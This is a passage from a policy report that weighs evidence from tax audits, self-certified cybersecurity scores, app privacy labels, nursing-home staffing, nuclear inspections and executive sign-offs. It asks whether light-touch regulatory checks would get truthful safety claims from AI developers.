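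The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

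## Do letters and postal audits change behaviour where this has been measured?

Businesses usually pay more tax after a letter from the tax office, but the increase is much smaller than after a visit and tends to fade within a year or two. Postal audits have a more mixed record. In a large American comparison, taxpayers reported more tax after some and slightly less after others.

### Why tax is the best-measured case

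Nobody has tested whether a letter changes an AI developer's conduct by writing to some developers and not to others. Tax offices regularly run such tests. They deal with so many taxpayers that they can choose at random who gets a letter, who gets a visit and who hears nothing. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, so if one group later pays more, the letter or visit is very probably the reason. The office also routinely receives everyone's later returns and payments, including those of people it never contacted.

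Measuring the effect of letters requires a comparison group that receives none. In one experiment, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wrote to firms whose tax payments had been falling for a year. Payments then recovered a little even among similar firms that got no letter, because a firm that has just had a bad year often does better in the next. Without those firms, the IRS would have credited its letters with the whole recovery. A regulator could easily make this mistake if it questions AI developers after a run of incidents and sees fewer incidents the following year.

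### A letter or a visit

The 12,172 firms in that experiment were behind, or at risk of falling behind, on payroll taxes and on the income tax they withhold from their staff (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, 2018). In early 2015 the IRS sent about a third of the firms a letter about the drop in their payments, their legal duties and the possible penalties. It sent officers to visit another third to discuss much the same things, and left the rest alone.

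| Compared with firms left alone | Letter | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid after one quarter | 34% more | 276% more |
| Tax paid after four quarters | No clear effect | 98% more |
| Share of firms paying anything after one quarter | 3 points higher | 13 points higher |
| Tax paid by other clients of the same tax preparer | No clear effect | 2% more |
| Cost to the IRS per firm | $4 | $220 |

Firms that still looked risky after a quarter got a second letter or a second visit. This happened to 28% of the firms in the letter group, yet the letters had no clear effect beyond the first quarter.

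The percentages overstate the effect of the visits. Boning and colleagues measured tax on a logarithmic scale, on which a firm that goes from paying nothing to paying $10,000 changes far more than one that goes from $10,000 to $20,000. Judging by the averages in the paper, firms that would otherwise have paid nothing account for roughly nine-tenths of the measured effect of a visit and nearly all of the effect of a letter. The IRS mostly got some non-payers to start paying, rather than getting the typical firm to triple its payments. Non-payment is the easiest kind of breach for a tax office to see.

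After a visit to a firm, the other clients of its tax preparer, about 24 firms on average, paid 2% more in the next quarter. News of the visit seems to have spread, which would be general deterrence, but the evidence is weak enough that chance could explain the increase. Letters had no such effect, and neither letters nor visits clearly changed what neighbouring firms paid.

Subsidiaries of visited firms paid less. The paper reports a fall of 9.3%, although its estimate works out at about 7%. The parent company may have been short of cash after paying its own arrears, or the group may have moved its underpayment to where the IRS was not looking. Only 49 firms in the experiment had subsidiaries, so the evidence is weak. But if a regulator asked detailed questions about an AI developer's flagship model, the developer could similarly take testers away from the models it had not been asked about.

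A Norwegian comparison is less clear. Lange (2025), in *Hard versus Soft Intervention*, followed 1,974 randomly chosen firms that the tax authority audited on site in 2018 and 8,000 others that received an electronic letter. Compared with firms that got neither, the audited firms paid 13.2% more payroll tax that year and the letter group 1.8% more. A year later, the audited firms paid about 4% more and the letter group about 12% more.

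Most of these differences could be due to chance. Lange calls the audit effect significant in his abstract, but it does not meet the usual 5% standard. Only the letter group's 2019 result meets that standard or comes close, depending on how he calculates the margin of error. He also reports that firms that opened the letter paid 16% more payroll tax in 2018 than firms without one. But firms in the letter group had already paid about 12% more in 2017, before the letters went out, so most of that gap can't be an effect of reading them.

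The letters and the firms that received them also differed between the two countries. The American firms were already under suspicion, and their letter mentioned penalties. The Norwegian authority chose firms at random from labour-intensive industries, and its letter listed seven reporting duties without any threat. This was closer to a reminder, which could help a firm that had made an honest mistake but gave a dishonest firm little reason to change.

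### Fear or calculation?

Under the inequality p × F > C, a letter should work by making discovery look more likely or more costly. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017, *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*) tested this in an experiment with Uruguay's tax authority, sending letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that pay value-added tax (VAT).

Every firm in the main experiment got a letter, so the results show the effect of the letter's contents, not of being contacted by the tax authority. Some letters contained only routine information. Firms whose letters also stated the likelihood of an audit and the size of the penalty for evasion paid 7.0% more VAT over the next year than firms with the routine letter. A warning that evasion doubles the chance of an audit raised payments by 7.1%, and a paragraph about the schools and police cars that the lost tax could have paid for raised them by 5.1%.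 In the second year, the effects of the two audit messages were about half as large and no longer distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the public spending message had disappeared.

If firms evade 26% of the VAT they owe, as an earlier estimate for Uruguay suggests, a 7% increase in payments would mean they evade about a fifth less. Bérgolo and colleagues put the reduction at 27%, but they divide the 7% by the evasion rate, even though the 7% is a percentage of VAT paid and the evasion rate is a percentage of VAT owed. The 7% increase is close to the result of an earlier experiment in Chile, where a letter threatening an audit raised VAT payments by 7.6%.

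The researchers then looked at whether firms responded to the size of the audit probabilities and penalties in their letters. They had calculated each audit probability from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so one firm might be told it had a 2% chance of an audit and a very similar firm 25%. The stated penalties varied in the same way, from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax. Firms that were told higher figures paid no more than the others. A version of the standard tax model fitted to Uruguay predicts that payments rise by about 4.5% for each extra percentage point of audit probability, but the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.4%.

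The letters seem to have lowered firms' estimates of their audit risk, yet the firms paid more tax. In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no audit information guessed on average that they had a 41% chance of an audit within three years, while those that had received the statistics guessed 35%. The true figure was about 12%. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that mentioning audits frightens business owners whatever the odds. But the survey covered only about 500 firms, and some may have reported a lower risk because they had stopped cheating.

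A second experiment was less conclusive. The authority told some high-risk firms that they had a 25% chance of an audit the next year, and others that they had a 50% chance. The second group paid about 5% more VAT, but the difference could be due to chance.

If companies react more to the thought of an inspection than to its probability, a questionnaire might deter them even if the regulator rarely follows up. But Bérgolo and colleagues studied firms small enough for the owner to open the letter. They excluded firms that paid more than $100,000 a year in VAT, partly because a letter to a large firm might never reach the person who decides. A frontier developer would probably pass a regulator's letter to its lawyers, who are used to estimating the odds of enforcement.

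### When the audit comes by post

In a postal audit, the tax office asks about particular items on a return and the taxpayer sends in documents to support them. It is narrower than a face-to-face audit and relies heavily on what the taxpayer chooses to send, so it is the closest tax equivalent to a light audit of an AI developer. The IRS did more than 80% of its audits of individuals in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it did about 85% by post.

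Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied what some 380,000 self-employed Americans reported to the IRS in the years around 2014. The IRS had audited over 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post. It had picked people it considered risky rather than choosing at random, so the researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited group on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's own risk score. They then compared how reported tax changed in each group. The results could still be wrong if the IRS chose people for reasons that the data do not capture.

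Timing made a large difference. An early audit began before the taxpayer had filed the next year's return, and a late one began after that.

| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterwards | Average cost of the audit | Extra tax reported per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, early | 42% more, or $2,500 a year for two years | $6,418 | $0.78 |
| Face to face, late | 21% more, or $1,600 | $6,418 | $0.25 |
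| Postal, early | 3% less in the first year and 6% less in the second, or $198 in all | $564 | −$0.35 |
| Postal, late | 26% more, or $1,294 in the first year | $564 | $2.29 |

Beer and colleagues report the changes and the average costs. The last column shows one divided by the other, assuming that the $2,500 is a yearly average. They found a similar pattern for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013, so the result is unlikely to be a one-year fluke.

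The study found no explanation for why people reported less after an early postal audit. Two possible explanations would also apply to late postal audits. One is that people cheat more after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow soon, as sometimes happens in laboratory experiments. The other is that taxpayers shrug off a postal audit because it is narrow and impersonal. Early and late postal audits often concerned different items, but this did not account for the difference in their effects either. The fall in reporting came mainly from people who reported no taxable income or more than $70,000.

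Some taxpayers may not have noticed that they were being audited. In a survey of people the IRS had audited, most of those who had met an examiner knew it was an audit, but most of those audited by post said they had never been audited. About 40% of people sent a postal audit notice never responded. A frontier developer may take a European Commission letter headed "Simple request for information" less seriously than a visit, though it will not overlook the letter.

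An audit's findings may matter more than how it is delivered. In earlier work that Beer and colleagues cite, taxpayers whose misreporting went undetected in an audit tended to report less afterwards. By contrast, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, studied random audits in Norway that carried no penalty. When the authority found errors, the taxpayers reported more accurately for the next six years. Beer and colleagues describe these as narrow postal audits, so a light check can have a lasting effect if it catches the mistake. Hebous and colleagues think that being caught and understanding the rules better may both have contributed.

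A questionnaire could therefore be worse than none if AI developers can pass it with vague answers. But a developer whose mistake is caught through a questionnaire might become more careful, even without a fine.

### More per dollar, less per case

A late postal audit raised the tax that taxpayers later reported by $1,294, compared with $1,600 for a late face-to-face audit. But the postal audit cost about one-eleventh as much, so it brought in about nine times as much per dollar the IRS spent. About half of postal audits come early, however, and these seem to do harm. Averaged over early and late audits, a postal audit raised later reported tax by about $548, slightly less than it cost. That is still more per dollar than either kind of face-to-face audit.

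These calculations leave out any effect on people who only hear about an audit, and the tax that the audit recovers directly, which may be much larger than its effect on later returns. They cover only one or two years, so they would understate the benefit of an audit whose effect lasted longer. The costs are general averages, while the effects are for the self-employed. The IRS also sends different cases to each kind of audit, so a complicated case moved from a face-to-face audit to a postal one might yield much less than the average.

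Letters look even more cost-effective than visits. For the $220 cost of one visit, the IRS could send 55 letters, which Boning and colleagues estimate would bring in about $726,000, compared with $111,000 from the visit. Both amounts are probably far too high, because they applied their percentages to an average payment of $39,071, which a few very large firms had raised. The median firm paid $2,846. But the ranking does not depend on these amounts, since a letter got about a quarter as many extra firms to pay something as a visit did, at one fifty-fifth of the cost.

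Boning and colleagues point out a more serious problem. The IRS routinely visits firms it considers riskier than those in the experiment, and the letters may have worked because recipients knew this. If the IRS replaced its visits with letters, the letters might stop working. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the IRS did not vary how often it visited those riskier firms.

Lange also concludes that letters can be better value, since an on-site audit in Norway cost 12,740 kroner and brought in only about 1,900 kroner of extra payroll tax in its first year. But he calculates the 1,900 kroner by applying the 13.2% effect to the average firm's yearly increase in payroll tax instead of to the tax itself. An audited firm had paid roughly 285,000 kroner the year before, and 13.2% of that is about 37,600 kroner, around three times the cost of the audit. Given how uncertain the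 13.2% is, his data don't show whether the audits brought in more than they cost.

### Does this carry over to AI developers?

A letter can change a company's statement only if the company could misstate it without being caught automatically. American employers report their staff's wages to the IRS, which compares them with the employees' own returns and corrects any difference automatically. An employee who understates a wage will be caught even without an audit, so the threat of one should make no difference. Bérgolo and colleagues take this point from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), in which Kleven and colleagues describe a Danish audit experiment, and they chose to study VAT in Uruguay because the invoices were on paper and the tax authority could compare them only during an audit.

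Even these records can't be relied on if the third party gains from the lie. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* uses random on-site audits of 2,462 Norwegian firms to show that some employers and their staff evade tax together. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI developer for further contracts might have a similar but weaker incentive to support the developer's false claims.

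AI regulators have few records of this kind. Hugging Face's disclosure in July worked like one by giving outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's account of its own tests. But if the invented developer tests its model for biological weapons risks in its own laboratory, nobody else has a matching record. Its claim is like the paper invoices in Uruguay, so a letter could have an effect, but the regulator couldn't tell whether it did.

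The correct answer on a tax return is a sum of money. Taxpayers may dispute what they owe, but few deliberately pay too much, so researchers can usually treat a rise in payments as a rise in compliance. Declaring more tax also means owing it, whereas an AI developer can improve its statement without changing its practice. AI developers also have no agreed figure for how much testing is enough, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have all disputed what their own rules required. A 7% effect on tax payments therefore doesn't imply a 7% improvement in safety practice.

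The question is hard to answer by experiment because there are so few AI developers. If the IRS had studied only 12 firms and visited six of them, the margin of error would have been about 26 times as wide, and the IRS could not have distinguished even the very large effect of a visit from chance. A regulator that sends a questionnaire to every frontier developer also has no uncontacted group, so it can compare developers only with their own past behaviour.

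The small number of AI developers also removes much of the case for postal audits. These save a tax office money because it has to cover millions of people. At the IRS's average costs, postal audits of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 would cost about $7,000 in total, and face-to-face audits about $77,000. An audit of an AI developer costs far more than a tax audit, but a dozen companies are not so many that a regulator must choose between examining a few thoroughly and examining all of them lightly, as a tax office must.

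Finally, a tax office can tolerate a lot of cheating. If letters cut evasion by a fifth, the government recovers a fifth of the missing money, and the firms that still cheat do no more damage than before. But with AI, one breach could cause most of the harm. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is then about 65%. If a letter cut each developer's chance by a fifth, as the letters in Uruguay may have done for evasion, the chance of at least one breach would still be about 57%.

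## What was found when self-certified claims in other fields were inspected?

Organisations that certify themselves have often fallen further short of the standard than they claimed. Seven in ten American nursing homes reported lower staffing once they had to submit payroll records. Two defence contractors that had declared near-perfect cybersecurity scored close to the bottom of the scale. These claims are more like AI safety claims than tax returns are, because they concern an organisation's internal practices rather than a sum of money. The nursing-home figures cover almost the whole industry, but the two contractors are known only because the government took action against them, so their cases are a poor guide to how common overstatement is.

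### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, such as encrypting files and limiting who can log in. Since late 2020, many have had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so scores run from −203 to 110. The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* describes three levels of assessment, the lowest of which is the contractor's own. The consultancy ITG notes that the department has low confidence in these scores because contractors produce them.

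MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company working for the Army and Air Force, declared a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company its score was actually −142, meaning it had failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million to settle, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

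The government brought its claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for public money. The act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* that MORSECORP's own head of security brought the suit. He received $851,000 as his share.

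The admitted facts don't establish whether the original score of 104 was a lie or a mistake. But from July 2022 the company knew that an outside expert had scored it 246 points lower, and it left the old score in place for 11 months. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after a lower outside assessment. A company can therefore end up paying for an honest error if it learns of the error and does nothing. The act also treats reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so a company can't escape liability by refusing to look.

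LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor for the Navy, declared a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The government alleges that the company had failed to put required controls in place since May 2021, so a later decline in security would not fully explain the gap. It also alleges that LOGZONE knew about this failure when it declared the perfect score, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. No employee reported the company. LOGZONE settled for $507,144 without any finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

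That may be less than the company saved. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that contractors in a 2026 survey budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for complying with the defence rules. Over the 46 months of LOGZONE's alleged failure, that is about $595,000. A company that saved the whole amount would gain even if it were certain to be caught, provided the settlement were its only loss. At the same rate, MORSECORP could have saved about $790,000 over the five years it fell short, so the prospect of a $4.6 million settlement would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 17%. Neither company's actual budget is public, and both presumably spent something on security. They may also have paid large legal bills or lost contracts.

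### How many contractors fall short

The government found weak security among contractors before it asked them for scores. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an audit of contractors. The Secretary of Defense had requested it after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents in about three years. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). Bass, Berry & Sims' *Vulnerable Systems* lists common failings at the nine, including inconsistent tracking of threats and unresolved vulnerabilities.

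In a 2022 audit of another group of contractors, the DoD Inspector General found that five did not use automated controls to restrict removable storage devices and four left unused accounts open. The auditors blamed the officials who managed the contracts for not verifying compliance, which a September 2020 rule required them to do.

John Ellis, of the agency that assesses contractors for the department, said that only 25% of the companies it had assessed over several years met the standard, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The other 75% had not necessarily made false claims, because a contractor that declares a score of 80 is admitting that it falls short. The average self-assessed score in the 2026 survey was 51, and a contractor with that score is admitting that it misses at least 12 requirements.

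The survey also suggests that many contractors don't know their true score. The share who were very or extremely confident in it fell from 89% to 65% in a year, even though the average score had risen from 33. The researchers questioned the 302 contractors in May 2026, when many expected outside assessors to start checking them that November. This may have led some to check their own scores more closely, although the survey can't confirm it. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services to contractors, so it benefits if they doubt their scores.

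The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the outside assessors, admits that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" compared with the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It explains that security staff who report a fault to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work. This would inflate scores without any executive deciding to lie. The Cyber AB has an interest in admitting this, since it supports its case for outside certification, but the pressure it describes is much like that on an AI developer's safety team before a launch.

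### A retreat from outside certification

The Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 in response to unreliable scores. Contractors would first assess themselves, and from 10 November 2026 many would need a certificate from an outside assessor. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the outside certificates. It still requires self-assessments and will carry out some assessments of its own, according to the department's *About CMMC*.

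The department argued that certification was too expensive and was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. It did not claim that self-assessed scores had become accurate. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The quote included preparation and fixing faults, so it overstates the price of the check itself. A company that already met the requirements it claimed to meet would have had less to fix.

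There were also too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed the certificate, but The Cyber AB had authorised only 92 assessment firms by December 2025 (Smith, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, 2026). By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms, and about 2,000 contractors, or 2.5% of those that needed a certificate, had obtained one. The inspector general had also found that the department did not properly check whether assessment firms were eligible (Reuters, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*, 2026).

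Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme in October. The suspension was still in force at the November hearing. The Cyber AB objects that self-assessment had already failed despite the threat of the False Claims Act. The MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases partly support this, because the threat did not keep either company's score accurate, but they can't show how many other companies it kept honest.

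### Privacy labels on apps

In December 2020, Apple began requiring app developers to declare what data their apps collect. It shows their answers on a label in its App Store, and when the labels first appeared, it told users that it had not verified the answers. Outsiders can easily examine an app, unlike a contractor's security, because anyone can install it and record what it sends.

In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues checked the privacy labels of 1,759 iPhone apps against what the apps did. About 22% of the apps had labels declaring that they collected no data. Of these, 80% contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that can send information about users to another company. When the researchers first opened the apps, 69% of those labelled as collecting no data contacted a known tracking company, compared with 91% of those labelled as collecting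 data. Apps with a no-data label were therefore only a little less likely to track users.

Not every contact breaks Apple's rules, which let developers leave out some data under narrow conditions. On the other hand, the researchers opened the apps but did not use them, so they would have missed anything an app sent later.

Many of the false labels were probably mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. The developers misread Apple's definitions and often didn't know what data the libraries in their apps collected. Some declared more data than they needed to, which someone trying to deceive users would have little reason to do. An AI developer that builds on another company's model could make the same kind of mistake when it describes the model's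 risks.

To address this cause, Apple has since 2024 required the makers of many widely used libraries to include a file describing the data the libraries collect. Apple's software combines these files into a report that helps app developers complete their labels. The report gives honest developers better information but does much less to prevent dishonest labels, because developers still write their own.

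### Nursing-home staffing

American nursing homes once reported their staffing on a form that covered the two weeks before their yearly inspection. The federal government used the answers in the star ratings that families consult when choosing a home. A 2010 law required the government to collect payroll data instead. Homes had to start submitting it in July 2016, and the government began using it in the ratings in April 2018.

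The *New York Times* and Kaiser Health News compared the old figures with the new ones in July 2018. Of the more than 14,000 homes that had submitted payroll records, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. Some of the decrease came from a change in which hours count. For example, homes must now subtract meal breaks and can't include unpaid overtime by salaried nurses.

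The two-week window also let a home mislead the public without reporting anything false. Using daily payroll data, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019) that homes had more staff around the time of an inspection and fewer afterwards, and that staffing fell sharply at weekends. A home could have brought in extra nurses for a fortnight and reported them accurately. The comparison can't separate such homes from those that invented the hours, so it is a better measure of how far the ratings misled families than of fraud.

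The payroll data also comes from the homes, but the government can audit it against wage records the homes keep for other purposes. In July 2018 the government cut the staffing ratings of almost 1,400 homes, about one in 11, because they had too few registered nurses or did not provide data proving they had enough. A home could therefore lose as much for failing to supply evidence as for poor staffing. By contrast, an AI developer that ignores a voluntary questionnaire usually loses very little.

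### Iraq's nuclear declarations

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked whether countries' declarations of nuclear material were correct. Its inspectors visited the places a country had listed, measured the material, and compared it with the country's records. Iraq's declared material passed these checks while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre the inspectors were already visiting.

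After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear activities and gave inspectors far greater access. Iraq deliberately concealed its enrichment programme, at first denying that it had one. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air, and Iraq admitted to the programme the following month. Even then it withheld information, some of which it released only in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes.

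The IAEA concluded that it had to test whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1992 its board reaffirmed its right to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires countries that sign it to declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared material.

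Traces of nuclear material can contradict a declaration that looks consistent on paper. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations in different years, so the country might have had more plutonium than it declared.

AI safety claims can also be correct but incomplete, as when the hypothetical developer leaves out a later test that went badly. To discover the omission, an outsider would need evidence the developer did not prepare for them, such as its computing bills.

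### Boeing and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX was only partly self-certified. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized employees paid by Boeing to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

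In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. An international review for the FAA had found another problem in 2019. Separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see the whole risk. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS.

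### The selection problem

Inspectors often go where they expect to find something wrong, so the rate of false claims they find can be higher than the true rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contractors overstate their scores. The government follows up tips about 50 of the 1,000 and finds that 40 have overstated. The rate among inspected contractors is 80%, while the true rate is 20%. Published cases are even less typical, because prosecutors rarely announce that a company's score was accurate.

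Selection bias can also make self-certified claims look better than they are. MeriTalk reports that 63% of the contractors in the 2026 survey that had already had an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. But these companies had sought assessment before it was required, and 97% had paid for outside help to prepare.

| Evidence | Who is in the data | Likely effect on the apparent gap |
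|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | One company whose head of security sued | Much too large |
| LOGZONE | One company that reached a public settlement | Much too large |
| 25% of assessed contractors compliant | Unclear how the agency chose them | Unknown |
| 63% passed outside assessment first time | Companies that sought assessment early | Too small |
| App privacy labels | A broad sample of apps, not chosen on suspicion | Small |
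| Nursing-home staffing | Nearly all homes | Small |
| Iraq | One country that had lost a war | Much too large |

The nursing-home data comes closest to avoiding selection bias, and the privacy-label study largely avoids it too, because nobody picked the homes or apps for looking suspicious. Both still contain measurement errors.

Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* describes a Defense Department survey of contractors that had given themselves a range of scores. This should reduce the bias from following up only suspicious cases. But an official said the assessors would check whether the paperwork supported each score, not whether the company had put the security measures in place. A contractor with well-written plans and poor security could pass, so the survey may understate the gap between claimed and actual security.

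Inspectors can check every organisation and still miss problems. Before 1991, the IAEA could have inspected every site Iraq had declared and still reported no gap. Because there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, a regulator could avoid most of the selection problem by closely examining a random sample of each company's claims. It would also have to look for models and tests the companies had not mentioned.

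## What makes a light check more likely to get true answers?

An honesty statement on a form does little by itself, and even a chief executive's signature seems to change little when nobody follows up. Companies keep promises about their own conduct more often when regulators already inspect them heavily. A regulator can also make lying riskier by protecting employees who report it and by asking questions where a single record could disprove a false answer.

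### Oaths and signatures

In 2012, five researchers reported that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, seemed to cheat less than people who signed at the bottom. Governments began trying the idea on their own forms.

The 2012 finding that people are more honest when they sign at the top of a form did not hold up. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues reported six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. The sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. All five original researchers co-wrote the new paper, which also raised doubts about their largest study, of 13,488 car insurance customers. Customers who signed at the top had driven about 15,000 miles less than the others before the experiment began, a gap that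 random assignment should have made almost impossible. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data.

These studies compared two places for a signature, and they provide much less evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. In *Collective Honesty?*, a laboratory study, nine of 23 people who signed nothing exaggerated their results, compared with two of 20 who signed at the top. The difference is large but the groups were very small, and Kristal and colleagues think they have too little evidence to judge whether signing helps.

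The wording of the promise may matter more. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. People take an ex ante oath before they have the chance to cheat. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online tax game for money, some without an oath. Ten of the oaths clearly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Experts could not predict which oaths would work best, so a regulator would do better to test its wording than to rely on experts' predictions.

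Other experiments also suggest that oaths reduce dishonesty modestly. Across the seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, if half of the participants would cheat without an oath, about 44% would cheat with one. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41% of messages were dishonest with an oath and 56% without one, though chance could explain the difference. The oath reduced selfish lies, which cost the other player money, more than lies that benefited both players.

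All of this evidence comes from people playing for small sums. Nobody in the studies by Kristal and colleagues could gain more than about $50, whereas the invented developer saves $10 million by skipping its tests for biological weapons risks. Lawyers may also draft the developer's statement, and the person who signs it may never have met the testers. Participants took the oath minutes before they could cheat, but an executive may sign months after the company decided to skip a test. If oaths help at all here, an officer should probably promise, before the test is due, that the company will run it, and then report on it afterwards.

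### A named officer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes some American executives personally responsible for what their companies state. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, know of no material falsehood in it, and have evaluated the controls meant to bring problems to their attention. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the violation is wilful, the limits are $5 million and 20 years.

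Personal liability can deter lying with a much smaller penalty than a company fine would require, because the signer gains much less from the lie than the company does. Suppose the executive who signs for the invented developer would receive a $300,000 bonus for launching on time. At a detection probability of 5%, it would take a loss of more than $200 million to deter the company, but a personal loss of more than $6 million would deter the executive. The executive might well value a career and several years of freedom at more than that.

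HealthSouth, a hospital company, shows how such a signature can work and fail. Its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, balked at certifying false accounts in 2002, then signed anyway. He went to the authorities the following March and later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The threat of prison evidently troubled Smith, who knew the numbers were false, but prosecutors could not prove that Scrushy knew. At an AI developer, the head of the testing team may therefore be a more useful signatory than the chief executive, or both could sign.

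Independent auditors also examine company accounts, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement in them came from the signatures. New York's cybersecurity rules are closer to a light check. Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services must file a yearly statement on whether they comply. Since a 2023 amendment, the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must both sign it. The statement must either certify that the company materially complied or acknowledge where it did not, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

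The department has penalised false certificates. National Securities Corporation, a broker, paid $3 million in 2021 after the department found that it had wrongly certified its compliance for 2019, although it had not fully introduced a second login step for its staff. Carnival, the cruise company, paid $5 million in 2022 over several violations, including improper certificates for three years. In both cases, the department investigated after hackers had broken in. It could then punish the false certificates as a further violation, but they had not revealed the weak security beforehand. The companies paid the penalties, not the people who signed the certificates.

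### A chief executive's signature without enforcement

The American chemical industry tried signed self-assessments on a large scale. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the whole industry fell. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Each year, members assessed their own progress on six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, and submitted the results, signed by their chief executives. No outsider had to verify the assessments. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

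King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using yearly reports from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and part of the industry. A company scored badly if its plants emitted more than expected.

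Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members began to improve faster.

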